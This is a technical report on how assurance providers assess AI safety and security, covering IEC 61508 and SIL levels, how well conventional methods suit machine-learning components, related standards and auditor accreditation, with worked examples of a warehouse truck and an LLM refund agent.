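# Safety and security assurance of AI systems: what it requires of assurance providers

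## What assurance providers do and how they assure conventional safety-critical products

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system or an organisation is true. The word also covers the work that produces that confidence. Assurance providers do this work for people who need to rely on the result but can't easily check it themselves. For example, when a chemical company buys an emergency shut-off valve, its engineers rely on a certificate from a firm that has examined the design and test records, instead of taking the valve apart to find out whether it will close. Buyers and regulators now want similar assurance for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the available methods come from conventional engineering.

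The term "assurance" comes from accountancy. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe an accounting audit as a check of a company's statements against its activities, and assurance as a wider job that also covers the processes behind the records. They apply the same distinction to AI, where an audit examines what a system produces, mostly after release, while assurance covers the whole of development. Usage varies, though. Certification bodies speak of auditing a company's management system (the policies, roles and procedures by which it controls a subject such as quality or AI), which is a check of processes.

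### Certification, accreditation and the three parties

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. Certification is a third party's formal statement that those requirements are met. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that an assurance provider is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. The accreditation body examines the provider rather than the products the provider assesses. In the UK that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains.

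The organisations that write standards usually do neither job. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508, the main standard for safety-related electronics. In the foreword to the draft third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the IEC states that it does not attest conformity and takes no responsibility for the certification bodies that do.

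Assurance relies heavily on standards. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". An assessor who compares a product with a published requirement gives a finding that a second assessor could repeat, whereas a consultant's favourable view of the product is an opinion.

How far a stranger can rely on an assessment also depends on who carries it out. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the customer checks the supplier or hires someone to do so. A third party is independent of both. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include another department of the same company. They prefer outsiders for the usual reason, to avoid conflicts of interest, but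 acknowledge the common drawback that outsiders may not get to see critical data.

### Safety, security and two examples

Safety concerns harm from faults and foreseeable use, while security concerns harm from deliberate attack. The two need different evidence because an attacker looks for the weakest point in a design. Someone who has learned how to trigger a failure may be able to cause it every time, even in a component that fails by chance only once in a million hours.

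Safety and security conventionally have separate standards. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 requires developers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to the IEC 62443 series and the ISO/IEC 27000 family for countermeasures.

Two invented systems illustrate this distinction for AI. One is a driverless truck that moves pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot ("the truck"). It has a camera facing the path ahead and brakes when a neural network, a program trained on example images instead of built from rules an engineer wrote, detects a person in the path. The manufacturer wants to claim that the truck will stop in time under stated operating conditions, such as a range of lighting, speeds and loads. It would be a safety failure if the network failed to detect a worker crouching by a shelf, and a security failure if someone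 printed a pattern on a jacket that stopped the network from recognising its wearer.

The other is a customer-service agent ("the refund agent") that a retailer has built on a large language model and connected to its order records and payment system. It chats with customers and can issue refunds up to a set limit without an employee approving each one. It might mistakenly refund the wrong amount, deny a refund to a customer who is entitled to one, or disclose another customer's order. A fraudster might also trick it into refunding an order that never existed.

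Few of the refund agent's failures would count as safety failures in conventional engineering. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), a short introduction to IEC 61508, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of physical injury or of damage to people's health. AI assurance extends the term to financial and other harm, and assessors with a machinery background will have to adjust to this broader meaning.

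### The providers and the UK market

The oldest providers began by inspecting ships, boilers and vehicles. DNV, a Norwegian classification society, sets technical rules for ships and checks that ships meet them; it also works in energy. The German TÜV companies and DEKRA test and certify machinery and vehicles, among other things, and LRQA was formerly part of Lloyd's Register, another classification society. These firms are now moving into AI. DNV (2026) argues that assurance methods from safety-critical industries already give a robust starting point for assuring AI, and TÜV UK is among the certification bodies working with UKAS on accredited certification of AI management systems.

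Accounting firms bring a different kind of experience, having long given independent opinions on what companies say about themselves. Specialist AI evaluators, the newest group, test models and the products built on them for problems such as bias, dangerous abilities or vulnerability to attack. Some evaluators are public bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute. On the security side, Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 firms in the UK, just under half of them headquartered there.

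The most widely quoted figures for the market as a whole come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employing about 12,572 people and generating about £1.01 billion in gross value added. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in, so it is smaller than their sales. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), mistakenly reports the £1.01 billion as revenue.

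A buyer looking for an independent assessor has fewer candidates than the 524 firms in DSIT's count. The largest group is 225 AI developers, and another 33 are companies that use AI and do assurance in-house. The rest are 84 specialists, mostly very small, and 182 diversified firms. DSIT also counts consulting, training and software tools as assurance, alongside assessment. The figures exclude charities, universities and research institutes because they don't sell commercially.

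Most AI assurance comes from developers because they can see inside their own models. But in focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants told DSIT's researchers that they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

DSIT projected that the AI assurance market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent trends continue. Ten months later, the UK government gave a figure of £18.8 billion for the same year, provided that barriers to AI adoption come down. The two figures rest on different assumptions, and they differ so much that both seem to warrant caution. In November 2024 the UK had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance, whereas certifiers of conventional electronics have worked to IEC 61508 since the late 1990s.

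### Assurance under IEC 61508, step by step

IEC 61508 deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. In IEC's example, a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before it overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to react to anything.

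The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The final vote on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to the listing for IEC (2026), and publication is expected in early 2027 (The 61508 Association, *Standards Development* page). Several industries have their own versions of the standard, including IEC 61511 for process plants, ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC 62061 is the natural choice for a conventional version of the truck.

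The work follows a lifecycle of 16 phases, from first concept to disposal. It begins with a hazard analysis. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. The analysis might show that a brake must come on before the cover rises more than 5 mm, and that the blade must then stop within one second. These two requirements describe a safety function, which is what the equipment has to do to prevent the harm.

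A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often the operator lifts the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. Worse injuries and more frequent exposure require a higher safety integrity level (SIL). Each of the four levels corresponds to a range of permitted failure probabilities.

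| SIL | Function called on once a year or less: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | Function called on more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

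The risk reduction factor belongs with the per-demand column and is simply one divided by the probability of failure. In a worked case from IEC (2022), a process with no protection would kill someone about once in 10 years. A safety function with a factor of 80 stretches that to once in 800 years. One divided by 80 is 0.0125, which lies in the SIL 1 band. (The same slide also places the factor of 80 in SIL 2, contrary to its own table.)

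The hourly column applies to the truck because people step in front of it far more than once a year. If the risk assessment calls for SIL 2, the function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. A fleet of a thousand trucks running day and night accumulates a million hours in about six weeks.

IEC also does not allow anyone to claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per demand or 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a single system, because it regards those figures as the limit of what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

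Next, engineers allocate each requirement to a part of the design and link it to the tests that check it. This traceability lets an assessor follow one requirement, such as the one-second stop, through the brake circuit and the controller's code to a test report. For software, the evidence includes test coverage. At lower levels, testers might show that their tests exercise every branch in the code. At some higher levels, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

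Some evidence supports the insistence on written requirements. IEC cites a study by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation in 6%. In nearly two thirds of the incidents, therefore, the primary cause was present before the equipment entered service. These percentages are rough because the sample is small (44% is about 15 incidents), but the large share due to specification is unlikely to be chance.

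People other than the developers then assess the result. The assessor must be a separate person and, as the stakes rise, must come from a separate department or a separate organisation. A new annex in the draft third edition gives minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. A developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated operating conditions. Many developers also go to an outside certification body, which follows its own written scheme based on the standard.

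The certificate applies to a particular version of the product. Developers use configuration management tools to record which code and components make up that version. IEC (2010), the software part of the standard, contains requirements for those tools and for any organisation that later modifies the software. After a modification, the product returns to whichever lifecycle phase the change affects. According to IEC, the third edition of the software part adds requirements on regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. Controlling changes matters because changes after commissioning were the primary cause of 20% of the incidents in the Health and Safety Executive's study.

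### Random faults and design faults

The failure bands suggest that someone has measured how often a certified function fails. For hardware that is roughly true. Parts wear out, and although nobody can say when a given relay will stick, large numbers of identical relays fail at a fairly steady rate. Engineers can measure the rate and lower it, by adding a second channel or by building in self-tests. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the standard measure of how much self-tests help, the diagnostic coverage:

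DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ_DD is the rate of those that the self-tests detect. Suppose the truck's brake controller has dangerous hardware failures at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, in the SIL 1 band. If the self-tests detect 90% of them and bring the truck to a halt each time, the remaining rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which puts the controller's hardware in the SIL 2 band.

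A design fault causes a systematic failure, which Rausand defines as one tied deterministically to a cause, so that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. If a programmer types "greater than" where the specification has "at least", every copy of the product has the fault from its first day. The fault has no effect until particular conditions trigger it, and then every copy exposed to those conditions fails in the same way. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists typical triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and bad data from a sensor. Adding a second identical channel doesn't protect against the fault, because both channels fail at the same moment.

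IEC accepts that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", so it instead requires stricter methods of specification, design, review and testing at higher SILs. A developer who has met all the requirements may claim that the function achieves its target failure rate. This claim rests on industrial experience and judgement, and is more a convention than a measurement. Software can receive a SIL 3 certificate even if nobody has observed it running for ten million hours without a dangerous failure.

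For this reason, a function's hardware must be reliable enough and have enough redundancy, and each device must separately have a grade for the quality of its design, called its systematic capability. The lowest grade limits the SIL of the whole function. If a controller has grade 3 and the sensor that feeds it has grade 2, the function can reach SIL 2 at most, however durable the parts are. According to IEC, the growing importance of systematic failures in complex systems led to SILs; in the 1970s, designers had worried mainly about hardware wearing out.

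### What the method takes for granted

The IEC acknowledges that even conventional electronic systems are so complex that it is impossible in practice to determine every way they can fail or to test all their possible behaviour. Assessors therefore run a limited set of tests, inspect the design, and infer the behaviour they have not tested. This inference depends on four assumptions.

Conventional assurance assumes, among other things, that somebody can completely specify safe behaviour in terms precise enough to test. The Health and Safety Executive's figures show that specifications are often incomplete even for ordinary control systems. Engineers who find a gap in the specification of a blade guard can close it by adding a sentence, but nobody can write a sentence that defines a person in terms of the pixels from a truck's camera.

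Assessors also need logic they can inspect. They read the code and circuit diagrams to work out why a given input leads to a given output. Coverage figures also depend on inspectable logic, because testing every branch is informative only if the program makes its decisions at those branches.

The design must not change after the assessment, so that the version in service is the one the assessor examined. According to DNV, this is where AI differs from older technology, because AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component and therefore needs more than a one-time assessment.

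Finally, the method requires a known environment. The IEC says that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and the environment it interacts with. The one-second stop holds for a particular blade, motor and brake, and for the temperatures and supply voltages the designers allowed for. Outside those limits, the test results no longer support the claim, even if every part works perfectly.

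## Which conventional methods still work when a product contains AI

Machine learning weakens each of the assumptions behind conventional assurance, but some more than others, and some steps still work almost unchanged. Developers choose a type of model and collect examples, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers match the examples well enough. Nobody writes these numbers by hand, but they determine most of the product's behaviour.

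Much of an AI product is still ordinary engineering. The truck has brakes, a motor controller, a computer and software libraries that do arithmetic, and an assessor can treat all of these as before. The main international guidance on AI in functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It accepts that assessors can use IEC 61508 to review the code libraries beneath a neural network. The trained model on top of those libraries causes most of the difficulty.

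### Specification and traceability

For a learned function, the choice of training data and the formula that scores the model's errors during training largely replace the specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian on a road. Nobody can list all the cases in advance, and a list might well omit a person in a wheelchair. Some standards for protective sensors break person detection into measurable parts, for instance by requiring that a certain number of pixels return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement specifies how well the sensor must measure, but recognising a person from the measurements is a further step.

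The truck can therefore keep its top-level requirement, to stop for a person in its path within stated operating conditions. But engineers will have trouble tracing that requirement downwards, because no part of the network corresponds to crouching workers. A developer can add photographs of crouching workers to the training data, but can't be certain of the effect, and the new photographs may also change how the network responds to people standing up. Designers of conventional systems try to keep protective measures from interfering with each other so that they can test each one separately, but a single trained network doesn't allow that.

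TR 5469 proposes tracing hazards to data as a partial substitute. Suppose the truck's hazard analysis includes a worker crouching by a shelf. The assessor first checks whether the data include that situation, and then whether the test images cover reasonable variations of it, such as dim light, dark clothing or a body half hidden by a pallet. The images must also be numerous and diverse enough to support a conclusion. The network's output should stay the same under changes that a human would ignore, such as a slight shift in camera angle. An assessor can audit this trail, but it is weaker than the conventional one because good data do not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

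### Code review and structural coverage

The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it looks much the same whether the network detects people or reads handwriting. Reviewing the code can reveal ordinary mistakes, such as swapping the red and blue channels of the camera image, but it reveals almost nothing about which people the network will miss. TR 5469 therefore treats coding standards as applicable to the libraries but "very difficult" to apply to the models.

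Structural coverage has a similar problem. A single photograph of an empty aisle can run nearly every line of the network's code, so a tester could report close to 100% coverage without ever showing the network a person. In conventional software, a program's structure roughly follows that of the problem. If loaded and empty trucks need different braking, the code probably has a branch for each, so testing the branches also tests both cases. Learned models mostly lack this correspondence. An assessor who finds a high coverage figure in an AI test report should ask which code was measured.

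Black-box testing, in which testers compare outputs with expected answers and ignore the internals, still works well. Mathematical proof works for parts of a system but rarely for the whole. Explanation tools, such as heat maps of the parts of a network that contributed to a decision, can help an assessor find out why the network made a particular mistake. They don't establish that the network is safe, because an unexplained process in one layer may invalidate what seemed clear in another. Occasionally, a developer can work out the rule a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary software, which conventional methods can then assess.

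### Failure-rate claims

Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware faults in the truck's computer in the usual way. But a SIL claim for software rests on long experience with strict methods for hand-written code. No comparable record links the strictness of a training process to how often the resulting network fails to detect people, so process documents alone are weak evidence that a neural network meets SIL 2.

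Statistical testing is the obvious replacement, and IEC 61508 already includes a version of it. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so its mistakes are systematic failures, but the inputs vary so much that engineers have to describe its performance statistically. According to TR 5469, statistical testing gives a confidence interval on the maximum error rate instead of a hard upper bound, and the result holds only if the test data resemble the data the system receives in service. TR 5469 also suggests over-representing rare but severe events in the test data. This is a sensible way to find dangerous mistakes, but testers must correct for the extra cases before estimating how often the truck will fail in a real warehouse.

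Developers often report accuracy per image, but the truck's safety target is set in dangerous failures per hour, and converting one into the other is not simple. If the network misses a person in one frame and detects them a twentieth of a second later, the truck still stops. But if a dark coat against a dark shelf confuses the network, it may miss that person in every frame until the truck reaches them.

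### Frozen versions and supplier evidence

Only a system that keeps learning in service is subject to DNV's (2023) warning that each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. The truck's manufacturer can stop training before release and record the parameters as part of the version, which makes the network as fixed as any other software. TR 5469 assumes a network fixed in this way, because its classification allows learning only during development wherever the AI can affect a safety function.

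A frozen network can still perform worse over time because its surroundings change. The warehouse might install new lamps or issue workers with a different jacket. Retraining can alter behaviour far from the fault that prompted it, so testers can't safely repeat only the tests closest to the change.

Relying on evidence from suppliers takes more work when a product contains AI. A manufacturer who buys a conventional brake controller receives a certificate with it, but a neural network often starts from a model that another company trained on images the manufacturer has never seen. Some AI tools are certified. The drafters of TR 5469 mention TensorRT, which converts a finished model into a form that runs efficiently, and contrast it with the off-the-shelf software that developers usually use to train models. Such a certificate supports confidence in the conversion and the arithmetic, but not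 in the network's ability to recognise people.

The retailer behind the refund agent is in a weaker position, because it typically rents access to a language model and can't examine the parameters or training data. DNV recommends modular claims, in which each company assures its own part and someone then checks how the parts depend on each other. This is sensible, but each company's claims have to cover what the others rely on. If a model developer shows that its model usually refuses harmful requests, the retailer still doesn't know how the model will behave with access to a payment tool when a customer lies about a missing parcel.

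| Conventional step | Verdict for the learned part | Reason | What an assessor can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Carries over | Hazards depend on what the product does and where | The same methods, with data and training added as causes of failure |
| Random hardware failure rates | Carries over | Chips fail at similar rates whatever they compute | The same calculations |
| Specification | Needs adapting | Examples replace detailed requirements | Top-level requirements, operating conditions and requirements for the data |
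| Traceability | Needs adapting | No part of the model matches a single requirement | Links from hazards to data and test results |
| Code review | Fails | People can't read behaviour from the parameters | Review of the surrounding code and of the training process |
| Structural coverage | Fails | One input can run nearly all the code | Coverage of hazards and operating conditions by the test data |
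| SIL claim based on strict development | Fails | No record links strict training to rare failures | Statistical testing, or a separate safety device |
| Version freeze | Carries over if training stops before release | Fixed parameters are like fixed code | Broad retesting after retraining, and monitoring for changed surroundings |
| Supplier evidence | Needs adapting | Certificates cover tools and hardware, seldom learned behaviour | The supplier's data and test records, plus tests in the finished product |

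### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts the cases

How much these gaps matter depends on what the AI does in the product. TR 5469 gives an example classification with six usage levels, shown here with illustrations from the truck.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The camera network triggers the emergency brake |
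| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make the decision | A network looks for signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't decide automatically | An AI tool writes code for the brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The camera slows the truck early, so the emergency brake acts less often |
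| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it has no effect on it | A network chooses where to store pallets |

A separate scale describes the technology. Class I covers AI, such as a simple linear formula with parameters set by hand, that developers can build and review entirely under existing functional safety standards. Those standards only partly cover Class II, but additional methods can fill the gap. Class III is AI for which nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III.

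At Level D, existing standards are enough whatever the class, because the AI can't interfere with the safety function. At every other level, Class II technology needs the extra methods, and Class III technology has no accepted route to a safety claim. The boundary between Classes II and III is therefore crucial, but the definitions do little to settle where it lies. To put the camera network in Class II, an assessor must already believe that the available methods reduce the risk enough, which is usually what the assessment was meant to find out. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on the report, Ladkin (2024) says it is an open question how to verify and validate such subsystems in safety-critical applications.

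TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a product can't conform to it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain them. The standards body BSI says the project is needed because existing cross-industry standards for functional safety do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI. The first part of TS 22440 sets requirements for use alongside those standards, according to the project entry for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. As in TR 5469, these cover AI inside a safety function, AI as a development tool, and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment.

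TS 22440 was still a draft in June 2026, according to ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety applications. Comments on the third part, which contains worked examples, had closed on 11 April, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In the abstract of a talk on the series, the safety consultancy exida describes the path as longer than people first expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered.

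Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, is also cautious. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Kindermann wrote that anyone who had to defend using AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. Kindermann added that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI that could have prevented an accident.

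Certification bodies might not wait for a full standard. At an event in Norway, a speaker for the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) expected them to "require" technical reports and specifications as well, and recommended using the relevant subsets of each. A buyer who sees either document on a certificate should ask which parts the assessor applied and, for TS 22440, which draft.

### Road vehicles, aircraft and railways

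In 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) for carmakers as a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. Developers use it with ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise from limits in performance even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly but be unable to recognise a cyclist in fog.

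Which of these standards applies depends on the component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of a conventional program that prepares data for an AI model. Engineers assess the program under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system, and the model under ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes development as starting with a safety argument and a set of AI safety requirements, then moving to data and model building. The requirements come partly from the vehicle's safety goals and the range of inputs it will meet, and partly from weaknesses that engineers discover in operation, so the specification grows after the first version is on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 allows for specification gaps that turn up in service, which IEC 61508 would count as failures of the process.

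Aviation has moved more slowly. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aircraft, formed a joint committee in 2019. In its first report, the committee concluded that existing aeronautical standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*). Manufacturers have reasons to want a way to certify AI. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility as a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

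The committee's planned standard is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish it in June 2026. The target is now 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft. Supporting material is due in June 2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Once the standard is published, a manufacturer will still have to satisfy the aviation authority to get an aircraft certified. In the EU, that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

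European railways are even more conservative. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), a draft amendment to the railway software standard EN 50716, recognises the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical and proposes examples of its use there.

### Letting a conventional device carry the safety claim

The most reliable way to avoid these problems is to design the product so that its safety doesn't depend on the AI. A conventional device, which assessors can certify by established methods, prevents the harm, and the AI performs the product's other functions.

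For the truck, the device could be a laser scanner. It sweeps a beam across the path ahead and measures how long the light takes to return from whatever it hits. If anything enters a set zone, the scanner cuts the drive and applies the brakes. It doesn't need to know whether the object is a person, a pallet or a broom, so the requirement is one that engineers can write down and test. Suppose the scanner has a SIL 2 certificate and the zone extends 3 metres ahead. The truck's stopping distance is

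d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the reaction time of the scanner and brakes, and a the deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the truck travels 0.6 metres before braking starts and 2 metres while braking. The total of 2.6 metres fits within the zone. A real calculation would add allowances for worn brakes, heavy loads and people walking towards the truck.

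The camera can now look much further ahead and recognise a worker 10 metres away, so the truck can slow down gently or choose another aisle. This saves time because the truck makes fewer emergency stops. If the network misses the worker, the scanner still stops the truck. The manufacturer bases its safety claim on the scanner, the controller and the brakes, and claims only better efficiency for the camera.

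Under TR 5469, such a camera is at Level C, because the report's example of an indirect effect is a change in how often a safety system has to act. To argue for Level D, the manufacturer would have to show that the scanner is adequate even if the camera never slows the truck, and that a fault in the camera's computer can't disable the scanner or raise the speed limit.

Assessors should watch for later changes that make the safety function depend on the AI again. To keep the truck from stopping for stray cardboard, an operator might let the camera overrule the scanner when the camera detects no person. The network would then determine whether the truck brakes, which is Level A1. Or the operator might allow 3 metres per second whenever the camera reports a clear aisle. The stopping distance would rise to 5.4 metres, well beyond the zone, and the truck would be unsafe even though the scanner's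 certificate was still valid. Even without such changes, the scanner detects only what crosses its beam, so if it scans at ankle height, it will miss someone leaning out from a shelf above.

### When a separate device is impossible

A separate device needs a simple measurement that distinguishes safe from unsafe conditions, and a safe action to take when it detects danger. Both exist for the truck, but for only some of the refund agent's failures. Ordinary software can reject any refund above the limit, check that the order exists and belongs to the logged-in customer, and block a second refund for the same item. These checks stop the fraudster who invents an order, provided the agent cannot bypass them.

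They can't establish whether a parcel really arrived damaged, or whether an unusual complaint falls under the retailer's policy. If a simple program could decide these questions reliably, the retailer wouldn't need the agent. TR 5469 describes the same problem in control systems, where limits that are too simple make the AI merely imitate the limiter. Refusing a refund isn't a safe default either, because a wrong refusal is one of the harms in question.

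A diagnostic system that looks for tumours in X-rays has even fewer fallbacks. No cheap, certified instrument can detect when the network has missed a tumour. Reporting every scan as clear would harm patients, and sending every patient for further tests would make the system pointless.

The usual next suggestion is human supervision, such as having an employee review the retailer's doubtful refunds or a radiologist read every X-ray. TR 5469 warns that supervision sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks. In its example, an automated car drives slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't notice the ice, can't see why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

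Another option is software that monitors the AI itself. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a vehicle monitor that detects failures in an AI component and switches the vehicle to a safe state, and presents this as a clear path to certification under ISO 26262. The argument depends on the monitor's diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that it detects. Engineers can count the ways a relay fails, but for a neural network they would need to know how many mistakes go unnoticed, which is difficult because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. The scanner avoids this difficulty because it monitors the aisle instead of the network.

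Developers can also run several networks and take a vote. If each of two networks misses one person in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one person in a million. But if both were trained on photographs with hardly any crouching workers, they will tend to miss the same people, and the second network adds little.

### Whether existing methods are enough for general-purpose models

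Assurance providers disagree about how far AI requires new methods. In its 2026 position paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, DNV argues that methods for managing AI risks are already available. Providers would model the whole system, including its users and surroundings, break the risk into manageable parts, connect each claim to evidence, and keep the evidence up to date. DNV sells assurance and has its own recommended practice for AI, DNV-RP-0671, so it has an interest in this conclusion, which may still be right.

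The opposing view is that general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the refund agent, need their own methods. Conventional hazard analysis starts from an intended use, but the same general-purpose model may write poems and approve refunds. People can type anything into it, so nobody can describe its operating conditions the way an engineer describes the lighting in a warehouse. An agent also acts in steps, so a series of messages that each look harmless might end in a fraudulent payment.

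Researchers are developing measures for this last problem. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, including how often it does something unsafe, whether it asks for confirmation first and whether a person can interrupt it. The results could serve as evidence in a functional safety analysis, though the framework is not itself a functional safety standard.

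DNV's approach works well for the truck, which has one job, a defined workplace and a safe state. It also works for part of the refund agent. An assessor can list the harms, separate the payment checks from the language model and write a claim for each. Conventional evidence is enough to show that no refund exceeds the limit, but not that the agent treats honest customers correctly. Established methods show where the evidence for that second claim belongs, but they don't supply it. DNV partly concedes this when it says that existing methods must be combined with the practices developers use to deploy and monitor machine learning, a combination it calls a new paradigm.

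The case for new methods is stronger when assessors examine the model alone. A retailer's refund agent has an intended use to analyse, but a developer who offers the underlying model to thousands of businesses can't analyse all their uses. An assessor of that model has to ask what it can do, including things no customer has yet asked it to do, and IEC 61508 gives little help with this.

But new measures can't replace the older framework. Suppose tests show that the refund agent takes an unsafe action in 0.1% of conversations. At 100,000 conversations a month, that is about 100 unsafe actions. The retailer still needs a hazard analysis to decide whether it can accept them, because that depends on what the actions are, who bears the loss and whether anyone can reverse it.

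## Qualifying to assess AI: competence, independence and accreditation

Assessing the refund agent requires hazard analysis and language model testing, and few people can do both. A provider has to check that it has the right people before it takes on a client. It also has to be independent enough for outsiders to believe its findings. Providers usually demonstrate their competence and independence through accreditation.

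A body that certifies management systems must review each application to make sure that it is competent to do the work. If it declines an application, it must give the applicant its reasons. It must also be a legal entity that others can hold responsible, sign an enforceable contract with each client, and have insurance or reserves to cover its liabilities. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reprints these rules from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for such bodies.

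### Which standard covers which work

Each kind of work has its own accreditation standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

| Kind of work | Standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditing how the retailer approves changes to the refund agent |
| Certifying products, processes or services | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifying the truck's laser scanner |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examining a truck as installed in one warehouse |
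| Testing and calibration | ISO/IEC 17025 | Measuring how often the camera network misses people in a set of test images |
| Validating or verifying claims | ISO/IEC 17029 | Checking the retailer's claim that its agent wrongly refused fewer than 1% of valid refunds last year |
| Certifying people | ISO/IEC 17024 | Examining candidates who want to become AI auditors |

Competence in one row of the table is poor evidence of competence in another. A firm accredited to certify AI management systems may have no one who can measure how often a camera misses a crouching worker. Buyers should therefore check which standard and which activities an accreditation covers. Some laws also require a separate official designation, such as notified body status in the EU.

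Attack exercises fit badly with ISO/IEC 17025, which requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and its results reliable. That requirement suits tests that use a fixed set of images, but a skilled attacker improvises, and a second attacker may find different weaknesses.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 and can also form part of product certification schemes under ISO/IEC 17065.

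It requires each auditor to have, at a minimum, a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of audit training and recent experience of at least ten audit days or three management system audits. Between them, the members of a team must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

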